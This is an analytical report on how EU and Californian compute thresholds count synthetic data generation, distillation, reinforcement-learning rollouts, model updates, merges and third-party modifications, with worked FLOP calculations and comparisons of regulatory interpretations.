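Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at about two operations per parameter of the generating model, while training on it takes the usual six per parameter of the student model. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) uses the same two figures to compare the compute required for synthetic data with that required for other sources.

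Suppose a developer keeps a share k of the generated tokens and trains on each of them once. Then:

generation / training = (2 · N_T / k) / (6 · N_S) = N_T / (3 · k · N_S)

N_T is the number of parameters in the teacher and N_S the number in the student. A model that generates its own training data and keeps all of it uses a third as much compute to generate the data as to train on it. With a teacher 50 times the student's size, generation takes about 17 times as much compute as training. If the developer also keeps only one token in twenty, generation takes 333 times as much.

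The formula leaves out the compute the teacher uses to process prompts and source documents, which is also two operations per parameter per token. It leaves out filtering too, which usually takes comparatively little compute. A grading model with a billion parameters could process 20 trillion tokens using 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

In one form of distillation, the teacher model computes a probability for every possible next token at each point in existing text, and the student model is trained to match those probabilities. They contain more information than the one token that actually came next. The teacher generates no text, but it still has to run a forward pass over all the existing text.

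### A small student above the threshold

Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 20 trillion tokens:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer keeps one token in twenty, or 1 trillion. It adds 14 trillion tokens of web text and trains a student with 8 billion parameters:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The student's total is 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP, 96% of it from generation. The student is the same size as Llama 3 8B and has the same amount of training data, but generation alone puts it above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

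Most of that compute goes into generating text that is not used to train the student. Generating only the trillion tokens the developer kept would have taken 8 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 1.5 × 10^24. With this teacher, the total stays below 10^25 FLOP if the developer keeps one token in eleven, but exceeds it at one in twelve.

### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission tells providers to count the forward passes that generate private synthetic data, even for samples they discard. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to get those 10.

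The table shows how the guidelines treat each kind of work. "Probably" means the guidelines don't mention the practice and the answer depends on the general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities.

| Computation | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Writing private synthetic data, kept or discarded | Yes |
| Writing publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Data experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards | No |
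| Training a teacher, a reward model or a value function | No |
| Running a teacher to get probabilities for existing text | Probably |
| Running a reward model to score rollouts | Probably |
| Rollouts that the model learns from | Yes, under the general rule |
| Rejected rollouts | Probably |

A reward model scores finished attempts, and a value function estimates how promising an unfinished one is.

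Classifying unused text as discarded samples or as a failed experiment can greatly change the student's compute total. Suppose the developer in the example has the teacher generate five batches of 4 trillion tokens each, using a different style of prompt for each batch. Researchers judge four batches failures and train the student on text from the fifth. The four failed batches arguably informed only the researchers, so the compute used to generate them is left out and the student's total is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer instead pools all five batches and selects the best text from the pool, the total is 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the teacher uses the same amount of compute.

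The rules also count the compute used to run the teacher, but not the compute used to train it. If the teacher were Llama 3.1 405B, the 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to generate the text would count, while the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model would be exempt. The student's total therefore depends on the teacher's size and how much text it generates, but not on how much compute was used to train it. A developer could overtrain a smaller teacher, get text of similar quality and report a much lower total for the student.

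The Commission applies the exemption even when the teacher and the student are the same model. The more sensible reading is that a provider doesn't have to count the same training twice. A literal reading might let the provider leave out a model's own training because the model later learned from its own outputs, but the guidelines also require the provider to include all compute that directly updates the parameters.

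The guidelines also do not explain how to divide the compute used to generate a dataset among several models. A developer that trains five students of different sizes on the same private data apparently has to add the full 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to each, which would put even a student with 1 billion parameters above the threshold.

### Publishing the data

The guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data because it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This reasoning doesn't fit a dataset that the developer made and published itself, but the guidelines don't limit the exemption to other people's data.

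The developer in the example could therefore publish its trillion tokens and try to bring its total down from 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP to 7.2 × 10^23. It's less clear whether the 1.52 × 10^25 FLOP used to generate the 19 trillion discarded tokens would still count. It might, because those tokens aren't publicly accessible. But by the reasoning behind the 100-and-10 example, generating the discarded samples is part of making the selected ones, and the compute used to make public data is exempt. To be safe, the developer could publish all 20 trillion tokens.

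Casper and colleagues would generally exempt open resources, but they noticed a similar loophole. A developer could openly release a half-finished model or dataset just to remove it from the count. They suggest that regulators may still want to count a resource if the same developer released it recently, for example within the six months before it began work on the model.

Publishing the data, however, gives it to competitors for free. If anyone can train an equally good student, the data no longer sets the first student apart from other models. This partly justifies the exemption under a law aimed at the most advanced models, but publication doesn't make the student any less capable.

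### When the teacher only supplies probabilities

Distillation with probabilities can put a student above the threshold even if no data is discarded. Processing all 15 trillion of the student's training tokens with the 400-billion-parameter teacher takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, again far more than the student's own training. The Commission exempts the teacher's training but doesn't mention its forward passes. These probably count, because the probabilities they produce are used directly to calculate the updates to the student's weights.

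Erben and colleagues would count them too. They list distillation with a teacher's probabilities as work that depends on the model in training, and they say that only inference should count for a frozen teacher. This is hard to reconcile with their exemption for reusable data. If a developer runs the teacher on a fixed set of texts, the teacher's probabilities don't depend on the student, so the developer could store them and use them to train another student with the same tokenizer.

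The same uncertainty affects the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Running a teacher with 10 billion parameters on the same text would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Whether the student counts as a general-purpose model could therefore depend on whether the teacher's pass contributes "directly".

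### Rollouts and their rejects

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute into three parts: generating the rollouts, updating the model, and running any model that scores the results. Leaving out the scoring:

C ≈ (2/q + 6) · N · T

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens the model learns from, and q is the fraction of generated tokens that it learns from. If the model learns from every rollout (q = 1), total compute is 8 · N · T, and generation accounts for a quarter of it. If the developer rejects nine in ten rollouts (q = 0.1), total compute rises to 26 · N · T, and generation accounts for 77%.

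Dividing the compute by 6 · N gives an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens. Each token the model learns from takes as much compute as 1.3 ordinary tokens in the first case and 4.3 in the second. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) makes a similar conversion to compare reinforcement learning with mid-training (a stage of further training on selected data) at equal compute.

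Generating rollouts that are later rejected could push a model over a compute threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains it on 1 trillion tokens of rollouts. If the developer uses every rollout, the total is 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it rejects nine in ten, it has to generate 10 trillion tokens to keep 1 trillion, and the total rises to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, above a threshold of 10^25.

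The 100-and-10 example seems to cover rollouts because they are private data that a model generates for training, though the Commission doesn't mention them by name. California and New York include reinforcement learning, which would naturally cover generating the rollouts as well as learning from them.

Erben and colleagues would count the rollouts a model learns from, for the same reason they count AlphaGo Zero's search. But they would exclude the reusable text that the teacher generated for the 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example. Their total for that student is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twenty-third of the Commission's.

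It's less clear whether rejected rollouts would count. The annex excludes operations whose outputs never feed into the calculations that update the model, and a rejected rollout fits that description. But most of the positions that AlphaGo Zero explored never became training examples either, and they still helped the program choose the moves it trained on.

Reusable text and model-specific rollouts are also less distinct for language models than for Go programs. *It's All Training* (2026) notes that laboratories put reasoning written by models such as DeepSeek's R1 into the pre-training data of other models. An attempt that suited one model's abilities when it was generated can still help teach another model.

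### How large the shares have been

In practice, generating synthetic data has usually taken much less compute than in the 8-billion-parameter example. An article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the model's pre-training budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. At that rate, generation would push a model over 10^25 FLOP only if pre-training had used at least 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

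GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, generated the phi-4 data. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so a provider that buys text from such a model can't directly calculate the operations used to generate it. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset made with 17 models, many of them closed. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute behind such services from market prices, but it would be hard to know whether the estimate was within the Commission's 30% margin.

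*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that generating the synthetic data, including training the generator, took 26.7% of all chip-hours for a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The share was lower for the larger model because pre-training it took more chip-hours.

The other project is *It's All Training*, in which the AI company PleIAs and its academic partners trained models entirely on a synthetic dataset called SYNTH. They started from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and generated almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. Generating the data took 6,145 chip-hours, while pre-training a model with about 600 million parameters on it took 843. *It's All Training* divides the generation compute equally among the four models trained on the data, so each model's share is 1,536 chip-hours.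 These figures leave out more than 81,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers the team used to train its own generators.

The team released SYNTH publicly, so none of the compute used to generate it would count in the EU. If the team had kept it private, all of that compute might have counted for each of the four models, although all four are far too small for this to matter.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the chip-hours used for reinforcement learning on two models. R1-Zero trained on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. R1 took another 41,000, and producing the example answers for fine-tuning took 5,000. Both models started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, whose full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the V3 paper as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026).

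The table compares these cases, mostly in chip-hours. The phi-4 estimate is in compute, and the DeepSeek ratio uses the full training of V3 as its denominator.

| Case | Generation or reinforcement learning, per unit of pre-training |
|---|---|
| phi-4, synthetic data | 0.25 |
| 400-million-parameter model, data pipeline | 0.36 |
| 1.1-billion-parameter model, data pipeline | 0.24 |
| SYNTH 600M, a quarter of the dataset | 1.8 |
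| SYNTH 600M, the whole dataset | 7.3 |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 0.04 |
| R1-Zero, R1 and fine-tuning data together | 0.05 |

The DeepSeek figures are well below the roughly 20% that Erben and colleagues give for R1's post-training, an estimate they took from Epoch AI. The share of operations is probably even lower, because chips spend more time waiting when they generate text. In its work on companies' research spending, Epoch AI assumes chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pre-training. R1-Zero was also a separate model, so much of its training may not belong in R1's count.

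Leaving out a teacher model is a well-known loophole, but these hours suggest it made little difference for DeepSeek's V3. Casper and colleagues criticise DeepSeek for reporting that V3 cost less than $6 million without including R1, its teacher, and conclude that the real cost was much greater. If the teacher took about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reports for R1 and R1-Zero, including them would add only about 5%. Experiments could add much more, but DeepSeek doesn't report their hours.

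Low chip utilisation also makes the hardware method unreliable for generated data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a dataset of 486 billion tokens that a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote in about 14,700 chip-hours. At two operations per parameter per token, writing the dataset took 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, only about 3% of what the chips could have done in that time. The actual total is higher because the model also read the source documents. But a provider that applied a typical training utilisation of 40% to the same hours would report about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, more than ten times the compute used to write the tokens.

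Reinforcement learning's share has probably grown a lot since R1. The article from Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers estimates that compute for reasoning training is growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and that it could soon make up most of the total. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that laboratories are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning. According to a marketing blog, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training its base model. In such a case, the final count is more than twice the base model's, so a model built on a base that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

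### Capability per operation

A high share of generated data would inflate the compute count only if the computation added little capability, and there is good evidence that much of it adds a lot. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers argue that reasoning training and distillation improve models more per operation than further pre-training. On this view, the bigger danger is that compute totals understate what a model can do.

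Their main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model they think OpenAI built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. They estimate that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using this compute for more pre-training instead would have changed the scores very little.

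Part of that gain comes from o1-high reasoning for longer when it answers, which uses compute after training. The article also describes the link between the two models and the amount of training as guesses. R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The article assumes that this took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. DeepSeek's own figure is about 4% of the chip-hours, which suggests a gain per operation at least five times as large as the article's assumption implies.

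The argument for distillation depends more on whether one counts the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute as training the teacher. Counting only that 3% would understate how capable the student is. Counting the teacher's training as well brings the total to 103% of the teacher's compute, which would overstate the student's capability, since it is slightly worse than the teacher.

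SYNTH has a similar problem. With the same amount of pre-training, the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. But it used about 2.4 times as many chip-hours as they did, counting its share of the hours spent generating the synthetic data. *It's All Training* doesn't report how the other models would have scored with the extra hours. The Wikipedia model had already made about 17 passes over its data, so more passes would probably have helped little.

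Reinforcement learning's advantage over pre-training may also shrink as developers use more of it. If a developer divides its compute optimally, an extra operation adds the same amount of capability in each stage, because otherwise the developer could gain capability by moving compute between stages. The large early gains therefore suggest that developers had been using too little reinforcement learning, but they don't show that an operation spent on it will always add more capability than one spent on pre-training.

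Two recent studies disagree about how the best split of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning changes as the budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that pre-training is the better use of a small budget and that reinforcement learning should get a growing share as the budget rises. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pre-training always gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls. We can't infer much about the largest models from either result, because the first study includes models with as few as 20 million parameters and the second is theoretical.

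Evidence from large models is also limited. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, says there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and its successor o3. It also says, as Ord does, that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, this is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But more training can also let a model solve tasks that it couldn't solve before, however long it thought.

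Excluding reinforcement learning or synthetic data altogether would therefore make the count a worse guide to capability. The EU's exemption for training reward models already causes some undercounting. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for the company's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the article by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers.

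### What the discarded samples add

Synthetic data can be valuable on average even if generating the last few discarded samples added very little, because selection has strongly diminishing returns. Suppose that the quality of generated text follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the developer's filter always finds the best samples. The table shows the average quality of the kept text, in standard deviations above the average for all the teacher's output, and the compute needed to get 1 trillion kept tokens from the 400-billion-parameter teacher.

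| Share kept | Average quality of kept text | FLOP for generation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 1 in 20 | 2.06 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 8 × 10^25 |

Keeping one in twenty generated texts instead of one in ten doubles the compute used for generation but improves the text by only 0.3 standard deviations. It also raises the student's total from 8.7 × 10^24 to 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes it over the EU's threshold. Real filters make mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller. If the developer discarded text at random, perhaps because it had generated more than it needed, the text would not improve.

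The Commission is right that a developer can't get the best 10 samples without generating the other 90, so it would be wrong to count none of the rejected samples. But counting them all in full treats the ninetieth as if it were as useful as the first. Erben and colleagues also object that one developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100, so the same sample could have taken very different amounts of compute to produce. They see this as a reason not to count reusable synthetic data at all.

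Using a larger generator can also add compute without adding capability. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* finds that models with 12 billion or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much chip time as smaller ones to rewrite web text, and that the resulting data was worse in most cases. Better prompts helped more than larger models. In the earlier example, a 27-billion-parameter teacher could generate all 20 trillion tokens for 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep the student well below the threshold. Harder material, such as long mathematical reasoning, may require a stronger teacher.

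In reinforcement learning, a failed attempt isn't necessarily wasted. Wilhelm studies a common method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, so the model learns from its failures as well as its successes. But if every attempt gets the same score, none is better than average and the group teaches the model nothing about the task. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance of this happening in a group of k independent attempts is

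p^k + (1 − p)^k

With eight attempts at a task, the chance that all succeed or all fail is less than 1% when the model succeeds half the time. It rises to 43% at a success rate of 90%, and to 85% at a success rate of either 98% or 2%. As the model masters its tasks, a growing share of the rollouts adds to the compute count without improving the model, unless the developer keeps replacing the tasks with harder ones.

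## Totals that grow across versions, merges and modifications

Developers usually keep training a model after they release it, and they often build new models from the weights of old ones. A cumulative count includes the compute used to produce those earlier weights. This total never falls, because no later step subtracts operations, even if it makes the model worse.

### One model from pre-training onward

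The AI Act requires providers to manage systemic risk over a model's whole lifecycle, but providers distil, compress and merge models, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission therefore defines a model broadly. The lifecycle starts with the "large pre-training run", meaning the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider, or others on its behalf, then does to the model counts as part of the same model, whether before or after release.

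The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft, treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model for the systemic-risk duties if it used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The final guidelines apply a one-third test only to modifications by other companies, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. The original provider creates a new model only if it does another large pre-training run.

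If a developer starts pre-training a new model from an earlier model's weights, the Commission adds the compute used to produce those weights to the new model's total. The total starts from zero only if the developer trains the new model from scratch.

Compute used to update a model after its first release probably counts toward the cumulative total. A provider might argue otherwise because the recital on cumulative compute refers to work done "prior to deployment", but each new version is trained before its own deployment, and the European Commission expects providers to track the total for the model's entire lifecycle.

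A provider whose initial estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must "closely monitor" both the compute it has used and the compute it expects to use. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the total passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A provider that has reserved chips for a year of large updates might therefore have to notify the Commission before the first release. The notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain the estimate.

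The running total now has practical consequences. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The broad definition can also help providers. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* suggests that a provider could update a model released before August 2025 and keep the later compliance deadline of August 2027, because the updated version would still count as the same model.

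### What the last update changed

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each later update trains it on 1.7 trillion tokens of fresh text, using 10^24 FLOP. The table uses the loss formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

| Stage | Counted total (FLOP) | Drop in loss | Loss-matched compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
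| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Update 1 | 7 × 10^24 | 0.0020 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Update 2 | 8 × 10^24 | 0.0017 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Update 3 | 9 × 10^24 | 0.0014 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Update 4 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.0012 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Update 5 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.0010 | 6.8 × 10^24 |

The fourth update brings the total to exactly 10^25 FLOP. The presumption of systemic risk applies only above that number, so it first applies with the fifth update, which raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 0.1%. The provider then has to evaluate the whole model and manage its risks, although the model had nearly all of its abilities at its first release.

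By then the model may also have fallen further behind its competitors. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the developer releases an update every three months, the fifth comes 15 months after the first release. At that rate, competitors' training compute would have grown roughly six- to sevenfold in those 15 months, while this model's total grew by a factor of 1.8. The European Commission judges "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models of the day, so the model would be less likely to have them when it crossed the threshold than when it was first released.

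The developer could avoid this by training a new compute-optimal model from scratch with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula predicts a loss of 1.914 for this model, against 1.919 for the updated one. The new model would be slightly better and stay below the threshold, but training it would take nine times as much compute as the fifth update.

These figures assume that an update consists of further pre-training. An update that uses reinforcement learning can add far more capability for the same compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, made large gains in mathematics using only about 4% as many chip-hours as its base model's training. An update of 10^24 FLOP adds the same amount to the total whether it greatly improves the model or only teaches it recent news.

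California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and modifications, so a model pre-trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and updated with 10^25 at a time would pass the law's threshold of 10^26 during its fifth update. The law counts "other material modifications", which suggests that trivial changes don't count. It has no equivalent of the EU's lifecycle rule, and a developer can't argue that its model is too weak to be covered.

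### Several versions at once

Developers also train different versions from the same base in parallel. Suppose the developer uses its 6 × 10^24 FLOP model to make five specialised versions, for fields such as law, medicine and programming, and spends another 10^24 FLOP on each. Each version's total, including the base, is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the five versions count as one model, however, its total could be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

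The European Commission doesn't settle this. The lifecycle rule seems to support the larger number, since all five versions are later development of the same model. The annex on compute supports the smaller one, because its test is whether compute contributed to a model's capabilities, and training the legal version added nothing to the medical version's. The smaller number is the better guide to what any one version can do.

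The Frontier Model Forum would let a developer with many versions above a threshold report only the best one in each period, judged by benchmarks or by the developer's own overall evaluation. Developers could still report others, such as a widely used version. The Forum argues that assessing every version would be extremely expensive and reveal little more.

This would reduce the paperwork without changing the count, so a model that crossed the threshold through small updates would still be regulated. It also assumes the best version matters most for safety. A version tuned for biology might have lower average scores than the general one and still be more dangerous.

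### Merging and reusing weights

In a merge, a developer combines the weights of several models into one set, for example by averaging them. The European Commission adds up the compute used to produce all the weights that went into the new model.

Erben and colleagues would count any shared base once and add the training unique to each model. Suppose a developer starts from a base that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two specialised models from it with another 10^24 each, and merges them. Counting the base once gives the merged model a total of 8 × 10^24. Adding the two models' totals, 7 × 10^24 each, would give 1.4 × 10^25 and put the merged model above the EU's threshold. The Commission's annex doesn't mention shared bases, but counting one twice would include operations that never took place.

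Erben and colleagues would count the compute of the largest component, instead of the sum, for models built from existing ones, such as a mixture-of-experts model whose experts began as separate models. In their example, a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The Commission's rule gives 10^26 FLOP, while theirs gives 10^25, which isn't above the EU's threshold.

Erben and colleagues argue that the joined model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. They compare it to an ensemble, in which software sends each question to one of several separate models and nobody adds up their compute. They concede that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Ten models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP each would stay below the threshold when joined, although their compute adds up to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. They know of no evidence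 that developers do this, and suggest that regulators return to adding up compute if it becomes a problem.

Together, the two rules seem odd because they count more compute for averaging models than for combining them in a mixture of experts, though averaging probably preserves less of each model. If the developer averaged the same ten models into one set of weights, and they had no shared base, Erben and colleagues would count all 10^26 FLOP. But the averaged model is only the size of one of the originals, while the mixture-of-experts model can keep much more of each.

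Experiments suggest that merging mainly increases the number of tasks a model can do. In tests reported in *Model Merging* (2026), researchers merged eight models, each fine-tuned on a different language task. One merging method retained 92.5% of the separate models' average accuracy and another retained 99.7%. The better merged model could do all eight tasks about as well as the specialists, but it was hardly better than the specialist at any of them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists as an open question when a merged model provably outperforms the models that went into it.

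The gains also shrink quickly as developers add more models. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the loss after merging k specialised models, or experts, with

L = L∞ + A/(k + b)

Here L∞ is the loss that merging approaches as k grows, and A and b are constants for a given model size. The gain from one more expert falls roughly as 1/k². In the median case, five experts delivered 85% of the total improvement and six delivered 90%. If each expert took 10^24 FLOP to train, going from six to nine would add 3 × 10^24 FLOP to the count and deliver at most the last 10% of the improvement.

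Fine-tuning models for longer before merging them can even make the merged model worse. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models fine-tuned for 2,048 steps averaged 90.0% on their own tasks, while models fine-tuned for an eighth as many steps (256) averaged 88.4%. But merging the models with less training gave results about 3% better under three merging methods and about 1% better under others. Language models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

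Merging is already part of commercial development. *Command A* (2025) describes it as a core part of how Cohere trained the model of that name. Separate teams each trained an expert model in one domain, and Cohere merged the experts, trying to preserve as much of their performance as possible. For this kind of merge, it seems reasonable to count the shared base model's training compute once and add the compute used to train each expert, since a developer might otherwise have trained one model on all of the same data. The total overstates capability most when a developer merges complete models that were each pre-trained separately.

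### When another company modifies the model

The EU has a different rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified version if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances. The new provider has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the company takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the modified one.

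The modifier may not know how much compute the original took. If it can't estimate the figure either, it uses a third of the relevant threshold:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise

This fallback is almost always stricter. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it, but one that doesn't can use only about a ninetieth of that.

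The European Commission made the limit relative because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one on the same text. It wanted to treat models of different sizes equally. But consider what the rule means in tokens. The original training took 6 · N · D operations, so a third is 2 · N · D. A modifier that trains all N parameters on M tokens uses 6 · N · M, and passes the limit when

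M > D/3

The token threshold for modifiers rises with the number of tokens the original model was trained on, so it is higher for overtrained models. Model size cancels out, as the Commission intended. To become the provider of a modified Model A, a company would have to train it on more than 1.1 trillion tokens. For Model C, which is less than a sixth of Model A's size and has a worse predicted loss, it would need more than 12 trillion. For Llama 3 8B it would need 5 trillion, compared with 53 billion if Meta had stopped at the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter.

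A model that has trained for longer may need less modification to change substantially. Springer and colleagues found that the same disturbance to the weights did more damage to small models that had trained for longer.

A third is also far more compute than it can take to change a model's abilities. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge say they have seen institutions fine-tune open models with far less compute and quickly change their capabilities in material ways. If another company had applied R1-Zero's reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's base model, it would have used roughly an eighth of the compute needed to become a provider, judging by chip-hours. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality,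 capabilities or systemic risk. But few companies far below that figure are likely to volunteer for extra duties.

The rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the company would not normally become a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The original provider would have to notify the Commission if it made the same change. The gap covers any model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding less than a third can take the total past the threshold.

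The European Commission's consultation draft would have closed most of this gap. It would have made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original model's compute plus the modifier's own exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original figure. The Commission reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model's systemic risks. The final guidelines don't include this test.

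California's position is less clear. The commentary *More on SB 53* argues that the bill needs to clarify how it treats modifications by third parties.

### Could a narrower rule stop developers from splitting runs?

The main argument for cumulative counting is that developers could otherwise divide one large run into several small ones. A developer could train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in twelve stages of 10^24, give each stage a version number, and claim that none came close to the threshold. The final model would be almost identical to one trained in a single run.

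A narrower approach would ignore updates below a minimum size. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, included a similar rule. According to a California State Assembly analysis, from 2027 the bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning used more than a set amount of compute. If a regulator applied such a minimum to each update separately, developers could keep their updates from counting by making each one smaller.

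The regulator could instead apply the minimum to the combined compute of all the updates, but this would mostly delay when the model crosses the threshold. With a minimum of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the earlier model's updates would start to count once the fourth brought their combined compute to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fifth would still take the model's total past the threshold.

A better option is to count only the training that led to a particular set of weights. This includes training the base model and every update leading to that version, but not updates that led only to other versions. The table compares the three rules in units of 10^24 FLOP.

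| Case | All work on any version | Only work behind one version | Pre-training plus single updates above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 12, split into twelve stages of 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Base of 6, five updates in sequence | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Base of 6, five versions in parallel | 11 | 7 | 6 |

The last column treats the first stage of the split run as its pre-training. Each stage starts from the weights of the one before, so counting only the compute behind one version catches the split run as well as the broadest count does. The developer could avoid this only by discarding those weights. It could still pass some of the old model's abilities to a new one through distillation, because the Commission exempts the teacher's training, but a broader count of versions wouldn't prevent that either.

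Splitting a run between companies is a harder problem. Under the one-third rule, one company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a second could add 2.9 × 10^24, and a third could add 3.9 × 10^24 to the result. The total would be 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither modifier would have used more than a third of the compute used to train the model it received. The companies couldn't avoid the rules by planning this together, because work done on the original provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. Independent companies could still reach the same total without intending to avoid the rules.

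Counting only the compute behind one version would remove the inflation from parallel versions, but a model could still cross the threshold on its fifth small update. Five updates spread over 15 months can involve exactly the same operations as one run divided into stages. A rule that exempted the updates but covered the staged run would have to depend on something besides compute, such as how much the model had improved since its last evaluation.

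## How many models are regulated because of this compute

Nobody seems to have published a count of the models that a law covers only because of low-value compute. Public data suggest roughly four such models a year at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and show no clear case at the American threshold of 10^26. Two other errors look larger. Ordinary models now pass the 10^25 threshold because it is old, and some very capable models stay below the thresholds.

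### What has to be true of the model

Low-value compute causes over-inclusion only if the model's total would be below the threshold without that compute and the model also lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to identify. If C is the counted total, V the part that added little and T the threshold, the total has to satisfy

C − V ≤ T < C

For overtraining, V is the counted total minus the loss-matched compute.

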